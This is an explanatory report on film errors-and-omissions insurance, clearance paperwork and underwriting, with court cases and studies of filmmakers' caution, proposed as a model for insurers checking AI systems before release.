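# Film clearance and insurance underwriting as a model for checking AI systems before release

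## How can an insurer decide whether something is released?

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is a liability policy that film and television producers buy against lawsuits over the content of their work. It pays legal fees, settlements and damages when someone claims a production infringed their copyright, defamed them or invaded their privacy. Distributors and broadcasters require the policy in their contracts, so an insurer can keep a finished film off the market by declining to sell one. The trade magazine *VideoAge* dates the American requirement to the late 1960s. Some legal scholars and insurance start-ups now think insurers could act as a similar check on artificial intelligence (AI).

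When a distributor offers to release a finished documentary, the contract requires written proof that an insurer covers the film and that the policy also protects the distributor. Many independent producers don't think about E&O insurance until then, according to Beer, Levy and Rosini, entertainment lawyers who answered filmmakers' questions in *Documentary* magazine in the fall of 2017. A typical contract at that time required at least $1 million of cover per claim and $3 million in total for three years, which cost $2,500 or more. The producer applies through a broker and includes a lawyer's opinion. A lawyer for the insurer then reviews the file, usually within a week or two. If the insurer will not issue a policy, the film "may be impossible to distribute", according to *From Script to Screen*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.

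The distributor insists on insurance because a court may hold it liable for a film it had no part in making. The producer has normally promised to reimburse it for such a loss, but the producer is often a company set up to make one film, and its promise may be worth very little. As Beer and his co-authors explain, the distributor wants an insurance company's assets behind the promise. This makes the insurer a gatekeeper, a private party whose approval a product needs in practice before it reaches the market. Insurers have a similar role in home buying. Most people cannot buy a house without a mortgage, and lenders require homeowners insurance before they grant one (Logue 2015, *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*).

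### The four parts of a private gate

An insurer can decide whether something is released only if there is a credible threat of liability, a buyer or distributor refuses uninsured products, and the underwriter can judge the risk and has evidence they can check.

The threat of liability comes first because without it nobody would pay for the rest. WIPO puts the chance of a claim over uncleared music in a film at "nearly 100%", on the grounds that films are very public and the companies that control music rights are sophisticated. This is a guidebook's warning, not a measurement, but producers and distributors act on it. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it too stands to lose money if the producer was careless.

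Liability alone leaves a producer free to buy insurance or take the risk, but a distributor that refuses uninsured films removes that choice. Where nobody refuses, films are released uninsured. Ravid and Candler's *Distribution preparation for independent filmmakers* reported in 2014 that digital aggregators, the companies that place films on online platforms, generally did not ask for E&O insurance unless the film was going to Netflix or to cable video on demand. The same film with the same legal risks could therefore need a policy on one route and not on another. Buyers also differ in how strictly they require insurance. Discovery tells producers that the insurer must approve their application before a programme airs, while ITV, the British broadcaster, warns only that failing to send insurance details by the delivery date may delay payment. For some activities the requirement comes from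 legislation, as in most American states, which forbid people to drive without liability insurance.

The underwriter, the person at the insurer who decides whether to accept a risk, must be able to tell a safe film from a dangerous one. WIPO notes that an E&O insurer reviews licences and contracts just as an experienced distributor would, and that distributors worry less about checking for themselves once a film has a policy. This saves work, but it also means that an underwriter's mistake may go unnoticed, since nobody checks closely afterwards. Insurers have some advantage over other reviewers because, as Logue points out, they collect information both when they examine an applicant and when they settle claims, and the industry pools much of it.

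A film underwriter relies mainly on documents: contracts, licences, signed releases, a search for earlier uses of the title, and a lawyer's opinion. Most of them come from the applicant, who wants the policy and so has reason to present the film well. To protect itself, the insurer can cancel the policy if the producer misrepresented something important. Doc Society's *Your Safer Film Guide*, written for documentary makers, warns that mistakes or omissions in the application may also lead the insurer to deny a claim later.

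### Some insurance terms

In *underwriting*, an insurer examines a risk to decide whether to cover it, on what conditions and at what price. The insurance broker Wong writes in *Errors & Omissions & Rights, Oh My!* that a film's underwriter wants to know how experienced the producer is, whether the work is fiction or documentary, and where it will be shown.

The *premium* is the price of the policy. At $2,500 a film, an insurer has to sell 400 policies to collect $1 million. That would pay one claim at a $1 million limit and leave nothing for staff or brokers. An insurer charging so little cannot afford to accept many films that are likely to lead to claims.

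The *deductible* is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, and the *policy limit* is the most that the insurer will pay. For example, a film producer might have a policy with a $25,000 deductible and a limit of $1 million per claim. If a lawsuit costs $400,000, the producer pays $25,000 and the insurer pays $375,000. If it costs $1.5 million, the producer pays the first $25,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the producer pays the remaining $475,000.

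An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a type of claim from cover. E&O policies typically exclude fraud and wilful violations of law, and they leave out soundtrack recordings unless the producer specifically adds them.

Deductibles, limits and exclusions all leave part of the loss with the policyholder, partly to reduce *moral hazard*, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A producer whose policy paid every dollar of every claim would have less reason to spend a week tracking down the owner of a photograph on a set wall. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes deductibles as keeping the policyholder's "skin in the game" for small losses, and limits as doing the same for large ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the long dispute over whether insurers' precautions reduce harm more than moral hazard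 increases it.

*Adverse selection* is the tendency of people with the worst risks to be the most eager to buy insurance. If an insurer charged every film the same premium, the maker of a nature documentary with an original score might go without insurance, while the maker of an exposé full of unlicensed news footage would buy it. The insurer's average claim would then rise, it would have to raise the premium, and more of the careful producers would leave. In the worst case this continues until the insurance pool collapses, although Logue thinks this is rare. Deductibles also help with this problem. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under certain assumptions, low-risk customers will choose a cheap policy with a deductible and high-risk customers a more expensive one without, which separates the two groups even when the insurer cannot tell them apart.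 Doc Society notes that insurers quote higher deductibles for films they consider risky, and that a distributor may take a high deductible as a warning.

A person or company is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Baker and Swedloff observe that most individual drivers would not be worth suing if they had no insurance. This weakens the case for relying on voluntary insurance, because someone with $50,000 to lose has little reason to buy protection against a $5 million judgment. Logue concludes that liability insurance cannot regulate such people well unless the law makes them buy it.

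### How an insurer changes what its customers do

Insurers have five main tools:

- They can charge riskier customers more. Car insurers adjust premiums to a driver's record and mileage, and Logue compares the effect to a tax on pollution, since the driver pays for the expected harm and can lower the bill by driving less or more carefully.
- They can set conditions. An applicant for E&O cover must certify that the producer and a lawyer have read the insurer's clearance procedures and will follow them. Clearance means identifying everything in a work that could give rise to a legal claim, then licensing it, removing it or documenting why it needs no licence.
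- They can inspect. The practice began with boilers and machinery, and most large property and casualty insurers now have a department that teaches customers how to reduce their losses. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers covering cyberattacks used to rely on annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously.
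- They can refuse cover. *VideoAge* jokes that insurers sell E&O policies only to producers who do not need them.
- They can refuse to pay a claim if the policyholder broke the terms of the contract, for instance by acting recklessly.

Only refusing cover can stop a release by itself. A higher premium deters a low-budget producer more than it deters a studio. Refusing to pay a claim comes after the harm and may leave the injured person without compensation, so its value lies in what customers do beforehand to avoid it. Baker and Swedloff also list controlling how a lawsuit is defended and settled, researching the causes of losses, and lobbying for public safety rules.

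All of these tools depend on contract. Unlike a government agency, an insurer cannot compel anyone, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor or, if nobody requires a policy, go without one. Policies also usually last one year, so an insurer has little reason to care about harm that occurs after a policy lapses. American law adds an obstacle to inspection. In most states, an insurer that undertakes to inspect a customer's premises can be liable to other people who rely on the inspection if it fails to take reasonable care. Some officials at large insurers told Logue that they hold back from giving safety advice for this reason. Logue could not verify the claim because the insurers own the data needed to check it.

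### What there is to check in an AI system

Checking an AI model before release can mean either of two jobs, and an underwriter would need different skills for each.

The first check is provenance: where the model's training data came from and whether the company that trained the model had the right to use that data. The likely claimants are authors, publishers, photographers and others whose work was used in training. The evidence consists of licences and records of what the company collected and from where. The nearest equivalent in film is the chain of title, the unbroken record of documents showing that a producer owns or has licensed the rights in a film.

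Safety testing, or pre-deployment evaluation, examines what the finished model can do and how it behaves. Testers might measure whether it can help a novice break into a computer network, or try to make it ignore its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside evaluators for some. The people at risk are the model's users and, for the gravest harms, strangers who have never used it. The evidence comes from experiments and can go out of date when the developer alters the model. Trout argues that insurers can obtain such evidence fairly cheaply, since anyone with access can stress-test a running AI system in ways that would be impossible with a nuclear power station. This argument deserves some caution because Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Trout concedes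 that the technology changes quickly and that insurers may continue to know much less than the companies they cover.

Clearing the rights to a model's training data and testing the model for safety are separate jobs. A model trained entirely on licensed text could still help people write malicious software, and one trained on pirated books could pass every safety test. An insurer might reasonably cover copyright claims but exclude harm from misuse, or the reverse.

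Who is buying the policy also matters. A *developer* trains a model, and the few that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A *deployer* is a business that uses or sells a product built on a model, often another company's. For example, a bank that deploys a customer-service chatbot on its website can tell an underwriter what the chatbot is for and which accounts it can reach, but will rarely know what was in the training data. The developer knows what was in the data but can't foresee everything its many customers will do with the model. The possible losses also differ in scale. A chatbot that misquotes a fee costs the bank a refund or a small claim, whereas Trout argues that a large enough catastrophe would leave even a frontier developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed.

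A business that builds on someone else's model is in roughly the same position as a film distributor. Customers may sue it over something it did not make, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier without insurance. Trout attributes the recent appearance of AI insurance start-ups to this kind of wariness among business customers, who struggle to assess young suppliers and an unproven technology. But a developer that offers its own chatbot directly to the public has no distributor that could insist on insurance.

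## What must a producer prove before a film can be released?

A producer must prove that the production company owns or has licensed everything in the film, and that a lawyer has checked the film for likely claims by the people and businesses it shows. The proof consists of contracts, search reports and signed releases. WIPO advises producers to start collecting these documents long before filming, because reconstructing them afterwards is difficult and often impossible.

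### Collecting the paperwork

The first document is usually an option agreement. The producer pays the author of a novel or script for the exclusive right to buy the film rights at an agreed price within a set period, usually 12 to 18 months with at least one renewal. The first payment may be a tenth of the full price. In one of WIPO's examples, the full price is 2% of the film's budget, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $200,000. For a script adapted from a novel, the producer needs the rights from both the novelist and the screenwriter. A distributor will later check that the producer exercised the option before it expired and paid.

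The option is the first link in the chain of title. The producer then adds contracts with the writers, director, composer, actors and designers, each of which transfers or licenses some right to the production company. Insurers and distributors want to see these documents, and so does the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which asks for the complete chain of title at least three weeks before filming starts. The most important item, according to the union's *Financial Assurances Checklist*, is written proof that the US Copyright Office received the documents.

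A specialist firm can search copyright records and produce a copyright report, which lists earlier registrations and transfers of the underlying work. Any errors in the records can carry over into the report. WIPO describes a film that the American registry still listed as the property of a defunct company, subject to the claim of a bank that had closed years earlier. The new owner had bought thousands of films and never updated the entry. France has a stronger system. Its public film registry holds the contracts, anyone can order copies for a small fee, and the earlier registration generally has priority in a dispute. But the registry does not judge whether a contract is valid.

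The producer also needs a title report. Copyright does not protect titles, but a film with almost the same title as a well-known book might make people think the two are connected. A search company looks for earlier uses of the title in films, television, music, books and magazines, and a lawyer decides whether any of them matters.

For fiction, a researcher reads the script for invented characters who resemble real people. If the script has a crooked dentist in Cleveland, and exactly one real dentist there has the same name, the writer should change the name. American films use telephone numbers containing 555 for the same reason. A documentary has few invented names to check. In an earlier guide for the International Documentary Association, Wong recommends a detailed synopsis instead, with special attention to minors, trademarks and people who have not agreed to appear.

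People who do agree sign a release. Wong advises producers to obtain the right to edit the material, change the order of events and even fictionalize the person. Otherwise someone might consent to an interview and then object to the way it was edited. A producer without a release can still win in court. The teacher at the centre of the French documentary *Être et avoir* had signed no proper release, and later claimed payment as a performer. The production company won, but only after the case reached France's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2008 that the teacher had been doing an ordinary job and had implicitly agreed to the filming, WIPO reports.

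A producer needs two licences to use recorded music in a film. The publisher usually grants a synchronization licence, which allows the producer to set the composition to pictures, and the record company usually licenses the recording. The producer lists every piece of music, its length and its owner on a cue sheet. Distributors and broadcasters ask for the cue sheet, the licences and proof of payment.

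Film clips are often harder to clear. The producer needs permission from the owner of the footage, and may also need it from the people in the clip and the owner of any music playing in it. Clip owners often decline to promise that they hold all of these rights. They sell whatever rights they have, under what is called a quitclaim, and leave the producer to clear the rest. A producer can therefore pay an archive for a clip and still face a claim from an actor who appears in it.

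A lawyer reviews all of this, ideally more than once. Beazley's *TV, Film, Webisodes & Theatre Producers E&O*, a London insurer's application form, calls for a legal review of the script before filming and another of the final cut. American documentaries sometimes use clips under fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. The insurer then wants a letter from the producer's clearance lawyer. QBE's *The Solution Application* (2015) requires the lawyer to state that they have reviewed the finished film and its use of the clips.

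### The application form

Hiscox's *Producer's E&O Application* (2011) is a ten-page form for productions with budgets of up to $20 million. The applicant attaches a synopsis, a one-page budget summary and, if the policy is to cover the title, a title report, and answers most of the other questions by ticking yes or no. Near the end, the insurer lists twelve clearance duties that the producer and the producer's lawyers must fulfil before the first showing, though not all of these duties have a matching question on the form.

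| Clearance duty | Question on the form |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain all rights in books and other literary sources, and trace the origin of every underlying work | Has the producer cleared the chain of title back to the original copyright owners? |
| 2. Sign agreements with everyone who supplied material, including a waiver of moral rights (an author's rights to credit and to object to changes) | Have contributors promised in writing that their work infringes nobody's rights? No question on moral rights |
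| 3. Have a qualified lawyer clear contentious material and any fair use | Will the producer use a clearance lawyer with at least five years of media law experience? |
| 4. Check the names of fictional characters and businesses | None |
| 5. Obtain the right to sell the film in all media and markets | Covered for music and clips only |
| 6. License all music and recordings | Does the producer hold recording, synchronization, performing and distribution rights? |
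| 7. License clips from their owners and contributors | Have the copyright owner and the people shown agreed? |
| 8. Deal with similar ideas that outsiders sent in uninvited | Has anyone submitted similar material? |
| 9. Report new problems as soon as they arise | None, but the applicant promises this by signing |
| 10. Clear bonus material in the same way as the film | Will DVD extras go through the same procedures? |
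| 11. Get permission from whoever owns a renewed copyright | None |
| 12. Make sure every contract lets the producer use the material and pass the rights on | Do transfers in the chain of title allow this? |

Other insurers fill some of the gaps. QBE and Travelers Canada (2013) both ask whether the producer has obtained a script report and made the changes it suggested. The sample form in WIPO's guide has several questions about works from before 1978. American copyright in those works ran for two terms. In some cases an author's heirs own the second term even though the author sold the film rights during the first, so a producer with a valid contract from the author could still need the heirs' permission.

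Hiscox also asks whether anyone has refused the producer a licence or a release after negotiations, a question that does not follow from any of the duties. It is probably the most useful question on the form, because someone who has already refused is a likely claimant. Other questions help the underwriter sort films by risk. The applicant must disclose hidden cameras and pranks, and can tick boxes describing the production as "controversial", "investigative reporting" or "innocuous".

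How much the underwriter sees beyond these answers depends on the insurer. AXIS (2013) asked for a copy of the production, or the script if it was a film for cinemas, along with the producer's standard contracts. It also asked for a copyright report and a script clearance report for cinema films, and résumés from producers with less than three years' experience. An earlier edition of the AXIS form asked how the producer checks facts. The Hiscox applicant could answer yes to the question about chain of title without attaching any contracts. The insurer can ask for more, but it relies largely on the producer's lawyer. On WIPO's sample form, the lawyers also sign and state that they believe the answers are correct.

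Clearance does not have to be complete when the producer applies. QBE accepts a promise to obtain missing licences before the first showing, and Wong notes that music and the title report usually come late in the process. The underwriter is then relying on a plan to finish clearance, and the ninth duty is meant to ensure that it hears if the plan goes wrong. But Hiscox reserves the right to limit the cover when a producer sends in new information, which gives the producer a reason to withhold it. A producer who does so, however, risks losing the whole policy.

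If the underwriter accepts the film, the broker sends the distributor a certificate that names the distributor as an additional insured, a party the producer's policy also protects. The certificate is one item on a delivery list that may also include the master copy, the cue sheet, the script and copies of the releases. AXIS's *Film and Entertainment* page lists cinemas and financiers among the parties a policy can protect this way. Many festivals now also require E&O insurance, according to the International Documentary Association's *Protecting Your Vision* (2026).

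### Who bears which risk

Each contract contains a warranty, which is a promise that something is true, and usually an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses if it isn't. The composer warrants to the producer that the score is original, and the producer warrants to the distributor that the whole film is clear. If the composer copied a tune and its owner sues the distributor, the distributor can recover its loss from the producer, and the producer from the composer, though insurance matters if either cannot pay.

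Distributors' own insurers also take an interest in this arrangement. In Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Media Liability Cover Pro Application* (2023), distributors must say whether they make every producer indemnify them and whether they demand proof of the producer's E&O insurance. Those that don't demand proof must explain why. So part of the pressure on producers may come from the distributor's underwriter.

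The protection for an additional insured is also limited to the distributor's liability for the producer's mistakes, as Beer and colleagues explain. It does not cover mistakes the distributor makes alone. For instance, when a distributor put an unlicensed still photograph on the DVD cover of Jean-Luc Godard's *Pierrot le Fou*, a court ordered it to pay the copyright holder. A producer's policy would not normally cover that payment.

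Limits are usually $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, but insurers sell other amounts. The 2023 form from Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. lists limits from $250,000 to $10 million. Deductibles also vary. Wong gives $10,000 as standard, while Beer and colleagues describe contracts that allow up to $25,000.

A total of $3 million would pay for six claims of $500,000 each, but legal fees can use up the money too. Under the Hiscox terms, defence costs count towards both the deductible and the limit. A producer with a $10,000 deductible who spends $410,000 on lawyers has used $400,000 of a $1 million limit and has $600,000 left for a settlement or damages.

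Distributors usually want an "occurrence" policy, which covers what the producer and distributor do during the policy period, typically three years, even if the claimant sues after it ends. The alternative, a "claims-made" policy, covers only claims made during the period. It suits films poorly because people may first see a film, and find a reason to sue, many years after its release.

### When an answer was false

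An insurer that discovers a false answer may rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Hiscox applicants agree that the insurer may do this if any answer was intentionally untrue or misleading about something material, or if they failed to pass on material new information. Even if the policy stands, it does not cover a problem the producer knew about when applying. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. excludes claims arising from such a problem and warns that hiding it may void the policy.

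California law allows an insurer to rescind the policy even when the policyholder's misstatement was innocent, according to LexBlog, although a policy may give the producer better terms.

Rescission can also hurt people who never saw the application. Troutman's *California Insurance Material Misstatements in Financial Statements Warrant Rescission* (2005) describes a dispute over liability insurance for Homestore's directors and officers. The court let the insurer rescind the policy for everyone it covered, including those who had not signed the application. The court observed that Homestore could have bought a policy with a severability clause, under which one person's false statement does not count against the others. Film policies have their own wording, but a distributor has the same reason to worry, because its certificate depends on someone else's answers. It would be wise to ask for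 such a clause.

### Completion bonds, production insurance and studios

A completion bond is a specialist company's guarantee to the banks and investors that the producer will deliver the film on time and within budget. If the production runs into trouble, the guarantor can put in more money, take over the filming, or abandon the film and repay the financiers. The guarantor monitors the schedule and spending, but E&O insurance deals with the content, so a film can arrive on time and under budget and still be impossible to release because nobody licensed the songs. AXIS lists bond companies among the possible additional insureds for E&O coverage, since a guarantor that takes over a film could face claims about its content.

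Producers also buy insurance against accidents during filming, but these policies would not cover a defamation claim. The International Documentary Association's *Legal FAQ*, a primer from spring 2026, describes policies that pay to reshoot lost footage, repair rented equipment and compensate passers-by hurt on a set.

Large studios have staff lawyers to do the clearance work and enough money to pay most judgments, so they can carry more of the content risk themselves and accept a much larger deductible than an independent producer could. The major American studios also run their own distribution offices, as WIPO notes, so no outside distributor demands a certificate when a studio releases a film it made. Insurers therefore have the most power to stop releases by small companies, which are also the least able to pay a claim.

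### An example

Suppose a producer has made *Rent Day*, a documentary about a landlord evicting families from an apartment block. An American streaming service wants it and requires the standard insurance. The film has four problems: a pop song playing in a passing car during an interview, a 40-second clip from a local news report, a mural on the side of the building, and the landlord, who refused to sign a release. Underwriters decide such cases one by one, so the outcomes below are plausible but not certain.

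The song is the easiest problem to fix if the editor can remove it. If the editor can't because a tenant is talking over it, the producer can license both the composition and the recording. A cheap licence for festival screenings would not be enough, because the streaming service needs wider rights. WIPO suggests agreeing on the price of those rights at the start, before the film is a success and the owner can charge more. The producer's lawyer might also conclude that the film needs no licence, since the rules for music caught by accident can be looser for documentaries than for fiction. An underwriter would probably accept any of these solutions if the paperwork supported it. If the song stayed in the film with neither a licence nor a legal opinion, the underwriter would probably hold up the policy until the producer dealt with it.

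For the news clip, the producer asks the television station for a licence and checks whether it covers the people and any music in the report. If the station refuses, the producer must disclose the refusal on the application, and can then either cut the clip or rely on fair use. The lawyer will have a better fair use case if the film criticizes the report than if it only needed pictures of the building. If the lawyer writes a firm opinion letter, the underwriter may accept the clip. If the lawyer is hesitant, the underwriter may insure the film but exclude claims by the station.

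Whether the mural needs clearance depends on how prominent it is. WIPO recounts a French case over a street painting that appeared for a few seconds in the opening scene of *Bye-Bye*, a 1995 film shot in Marseille. The court held that the painting was incidental and needed no clearance. An American court might rule differently, but a brief glimpse in the background is a fairly small risk anywhere. If the producer has also put the mural on the film's poster, that use is hard to call incidental, and the underwriter will probably want the artist's written permission. If the artist can't be found or asks for too much, the producer can design a new poster.

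The landlord is the serious problem, because the producer can't solve it by paying a licence fee. Documentary makers often cannot get permission from the people they criticize. Beer and colleagues note that these filmmakers rely instead on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The lawyer would compare every accusation in the film with court files, letters and interviews, and tell the producer to cut whatever the evidence does not support. If the landlord has declined to take part, an underwriter who has read a careful legal opinion might cover the film in full, perhaps with a higher deductible. If the producer filmed the landlord at home with a hidden camera and never consulted a lawyer, the underwriter may well refuse to cover the film at all.

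When the producer applies for insurance also affects what the policy covers. If the landlord's lawyer threatens to sue in March and the producer applies in June, the policy will exclude the landlord's claims because the threat is already a known problem. A policy bought during development, before the landlord heard about the film, could have covered them. For this reason, Beer and colleagues recommend that makers of risky films apply as early as the budget allows.

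The streaming service would then receive a certificate for a policy that covers claims from everyone except the landlord, the person most likely to sue. The service could reject the film, ask for a new edit, or decide that the landlord's case is weak and take the risk. If the producer left the threatening letter out of the application to avoid this exclusion and the insurer found out, the insurer could rescind the policy. Both the producer and the streaming service might then have no cover for any claim, including one over the song.

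## How well does film clearance work?

Film clearance can go wrong in two ways. A film can reach the public with material that nobody licensed, or a filmmaker can cut or pay for material that the law would have let them use for free. Missed licences are easier to study because rights holders sometimes sue, which leaves court records. Nobody sues over a scene that an editor removed to be safe, so most of the evidence of excessive caution comes from interviews.

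### Three films with missing rights

Universal released Terry Gilliam's science-fiction film *12 Monkeys* in late December 1995. In one scene, the main character sits in a chair that slides up a wall, and a sphere on a metal frame hangs in front of his face. The artist Lebbeus Woods had published a drawing of a very similar chamber in 1987. Gilliam admitted to the court that he had looked at a book containing the drawing while preparing the film's design, and had discussed it with the producer and the production designer. Nobody obtained a licence. In *Woods v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, Judge Cedarbaum (1996) found that the film had copied the drawing "in striking detail", down to the worn texture of the wall.

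Universal replied that the scenes filled less than five minutes of a 130-minute film. Cedarbaum held that what mattered was how much of the drawing the film had copied. Universal also warned of heavy financial losses, which the opinion does not quantify, and the judge answered that copyright law does not condone a practice of "infringe now, pay later". On March 29, 1996, three months after the film opened, Cedarbaum granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court can hold a full trial. It applied to the scenes that copied the drawing and would take effect once Woods supplied two registration certificates. A better search would not have helped, since the people designing the film already knew about the drawing. A report on the script would probably have missed the problem because the copying was in the set.

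Warner Bros. had a gap in its chain of title for *The Dukes of Hazzard*, its 2005 film of an old television series. The series grew out of a little-known film, *Moonrunners*, whose producers had licensed the television rights but kept the film rights. Warner discovered this well into its marketing campaign, according to Techdirt's *Unknown Movie Rights More Expensive Than Jessica Simpson For Dukes Of Hazzard* (2005). The film still opened that August, but the article's title suggests that the missing rights cost more than Jessica Simpson, one of its stars. Carefully tracing the rights back to their original owners should have revealed that the old licence covered only television.

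Warner had another problem in 2011 with *The Hangover Part II*, in which a character has the boxer Mike Tyson's facial tattoo. Tyson appears in the film, but he did not design the tattoo. The artist, S. Victor Whitmill, had obtained a release from Tyson after creating it, and Warner never asked for Whitmill's approval, as GDN Law explains. Whitmill sued about four weeks before the film was due to open.

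The judge, Catherine Perry, thought Whitmill was likely to win damages. Warner called its use of the tattoo a parody, but CBS News reported that Perry noted the film showed the whole tattoo in its original form. She still refused to stop the release because stopping it would have harmed cinema owners and others in the distribution chain, according to Courthouse News. Warner had already spent $77 million of its $81 million media budget (UIC Law, 2011). *Hangover II Will Be Released on Schedule* (Jacobson, 2011) reports that Whitmill asked for $30 million to settle, although a demand is weak evidence of what a studio eventually pays. The two sides settled before trial, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Be Ready to Face the Consequences, Warner Bros*. Warner could have avoided the dispute by drawing a different tattoo before filming.

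Cedarbaum gave little weight to Universal's losses, while Perry gave a good deal to those of cinemas that had done nothing wrong. In 2008 a federal court and a state court also refused to block *Expelled: No Intelligence Allowed*, a documentary that used 15 seconds of John Lennon's "Imagine", according to Falzone (2008), a lawyer at Stanford's Fair Use Project. A producer who skips a licence therefore can't be sure whether the result will be an injunction, a settlement or nothing.

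*12 Monkeys*, *The Dukes of Hazzard* and *The Hangover Part II* all came from major studios, which do not need an insurance certificate for an outside distributor. These films are therefore better evidence of mistakes in clearance than of mistakes by underwriters.

An independent film can also pass clearance when the producer's assurances are wrong. *Untold Stories* (Aufderheide and Jaszi, 2004) reports that Katy Chevigny told the cable channel Cinemax that all the music in the documentary *Nuyorican Dream* was clear, but the publisher of "Happy Birthday" was still asking for around $2,000, when every other song had cost $500. Chevigny's lawyer recommended telling the channel that it could not show the film. Chevigny decided to risk a lawsuit instead, and the publisher accepted $500 around the time of the first broadcast.

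### Lawful material that filmmakers left out

*Untold Stories* studied how clearance affects documentaries. Students and staff at American University interviewed 45 professional filmmakers about rights problems in their finished films, projects that had stalled, and other people's use of their work. They found the filmmakers through business contacts and festival catalogues, so the 45 are not a random sample. Each filmmaker checked a summary of the interview before Aufderheide and Jaszi analysed it.

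Most of the filmmakers said clearance was taking more time and money than it had a decade earlier. Jonathan Caouette estimated that the home-made film *Tarnation* had cost $218 in cash, but the final bill was $400,000, most of it for rights. The makers of *The New Americans* underestimated their rights costs by $100,000. High prices alone do not show that insurers or broadcasters are too strict, because owners are entitled to charge for rights they actually hold.

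A few of the stories are better evidence of excessive caution, since they concern material that the filmmaker probably had a right to use:

- Robert Stone's *Satellite Sky* used trailers for 1950s science-fiction films. The trailers were in the public domain, meaning that nobody owned the copyright. PBS, the American public broadcaster, still refused to show the documentary until Stone cleared the rights to the films themselves, which cost $25,000.
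- In *Flag Wars*, Linda Goode Bryant had filmed a woman singing along with the radio while painting her porch. A lawyer at a workshop told Bryant that this shouldn't be a problem. After talking to the music publisher and staff at a public television series, Bryant cut the scene.
- Jon Else filmed stagehands watching *The Simpsons* during a Wagner opera for *Sing Faster*. Else thought that fair use might cover the clip but did not want to go to court over it, and pasted a shot that he owned onto the television screen.

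Else called E&O insurance the "chokepoint" for rights. A filmmaker willing to take a legal risk usually couldn't, because the broadcaster would reject a film whose paperwork did not meet its lawyers' standards. Stone believed anyone who filed a claim on an E&O policy would never get insurance again.

But filmmakers also imposed these rules on themselves. Those who taught passed them on to their students, and some asked shops to turn off the music before filming began. When interviewers asked about films they had wanted to make but abandoned because of copyright, almost all said there were none. They had stopped considering ideas with serious rights problems. Aufderheide and Jaszi suggest that this may be the greatest loss, though interviews can hardly measure it.

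The study shows that excessive caution occurred, but its evidence can't establish how often. No court ruled on the scenes that the filmmakers cut, so some of those scenes might have infringed copyright. In several of the stories, a broadcaster or publisher caused the difficulty, and the insurer may not have been involved.

About half of each episode of *Eyes on the Prize*, a television series about the American civil rights movement, was archive material. The producers could afford to license the footage for only five years. By 2004 the licences had expired and the production company no longer existed. Else, the series producer, said that no channel could broadcast the series and nobody could sell it. Renewing the rights would have cost $500,000.

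Permanent rights would have prevented this, but owners do not always sell them. The distributor of another documentary, *Stevie*, wanted music rights for every future technology, and the music companies refused.

### How caution can change the law

When many filmmakers buy licences they don't need, they may also weaken the legal rights of later filmmakers. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, calls this "doctrinal feedback". American courts consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Gibson argues that the effect on the market matters most. If owners already sell licences for the same kind of use, an unlicensed use deprives them of a sale, which weakens the fair use defence.

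Gibson gives an example with made-up odds. In the first year, nobody sells licences for a particular use, and a filmmaker who relies on fair use has an 80% chance of winning in court. The filmmaker buys a licence anyway to avoid the risk of losing, and others do the same. By the third year, there is an active market in these licences. In the fourth year, a filmmaker with the same facts has only a 20% chance of winning, because the market now counts against a fair use defence. Uses that once seemed completely safe then become doubtful, and cautious people start to buy licences for those too.

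It may seem odd to pay for a licence with an 80% chance of winning. But suppose that the licence costs $3,000 and that there is a 10% chance the owner will sue if the filmmaker does without it. Suppose also that a defence costs $100,000, win or lose, and that a filmmaker who loses must pay another $50,000 in damages. The expected cost of going without a licence is then:

0.1 × ($100,000 + 0.2 × $50,000) = $11,000

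The licence is much cheaper, and $10,000 of the $11,000 is legal fees. So even a filmmaker who doesn't mind risk would buy it. Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, concedes that the original article overemphasised fear of risk, since lawyers' fees, damages and the threat of an injunction would lead most people to buy a licence anyway.

Insurers add to the pressure by asking about lawsuits as well as liability. Gibson quotes an E&O application that tells the producer and lawyer to consider "the likelihood of any claim or litigation". Applicants must also report earlier claims that failed. Gibson does not blame insurers for this, because investors and distributors are just as anxious to avoid a lawsuit. A filmmaker can avoid the requirement by distributing the film independently, but fewer people would see it.

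Some court decisions support the theory. In a 1996 case over photocopied university course packs, publishers who had persuaded many copy shops to pay licence fees used those payments as evidence against a shop that refused, and won. But in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner cannot take over a market for fair uses merely by selling licences in it. Neither case was about a film, and Gibson does not measure how far film licensing has changed the law.

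Critics also think fair use is easier to predict than Gibson supposes. The legal scholar Matthew Sag found that defendants had an 87% chance of winning in one favourable group of cases, where an individual had copied part of a work for a new purpose. Gibson replies that published decisions are an unrepresentative sample, and that a 13% chance of losing is still enough to worry a client. Gibson still advises clients to buy licences even when they would probably win in court.

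### Why insurers began to accept fair use

In 2007 Gibson doubted that filmmakers could solve this problem together, because they would all have to stop buying unnecessary licences and then persuade their insurers and distributors to go along. In 2020 Gibson wrote that this doubt had been mistaken.

Filmmakers' associations published the *Statement of Best Practices in Fair Use* in November 2005, with help from Aufderheide and Jaszi. It describes what documentary makers consider reasonable use of other people's work. The associations had no power to change the law, but a profession's practice partly shapes what counts as fair. If courts can come to follow a custom of unnecessary licensing, they might also follow a written custom of using some material without a licence.

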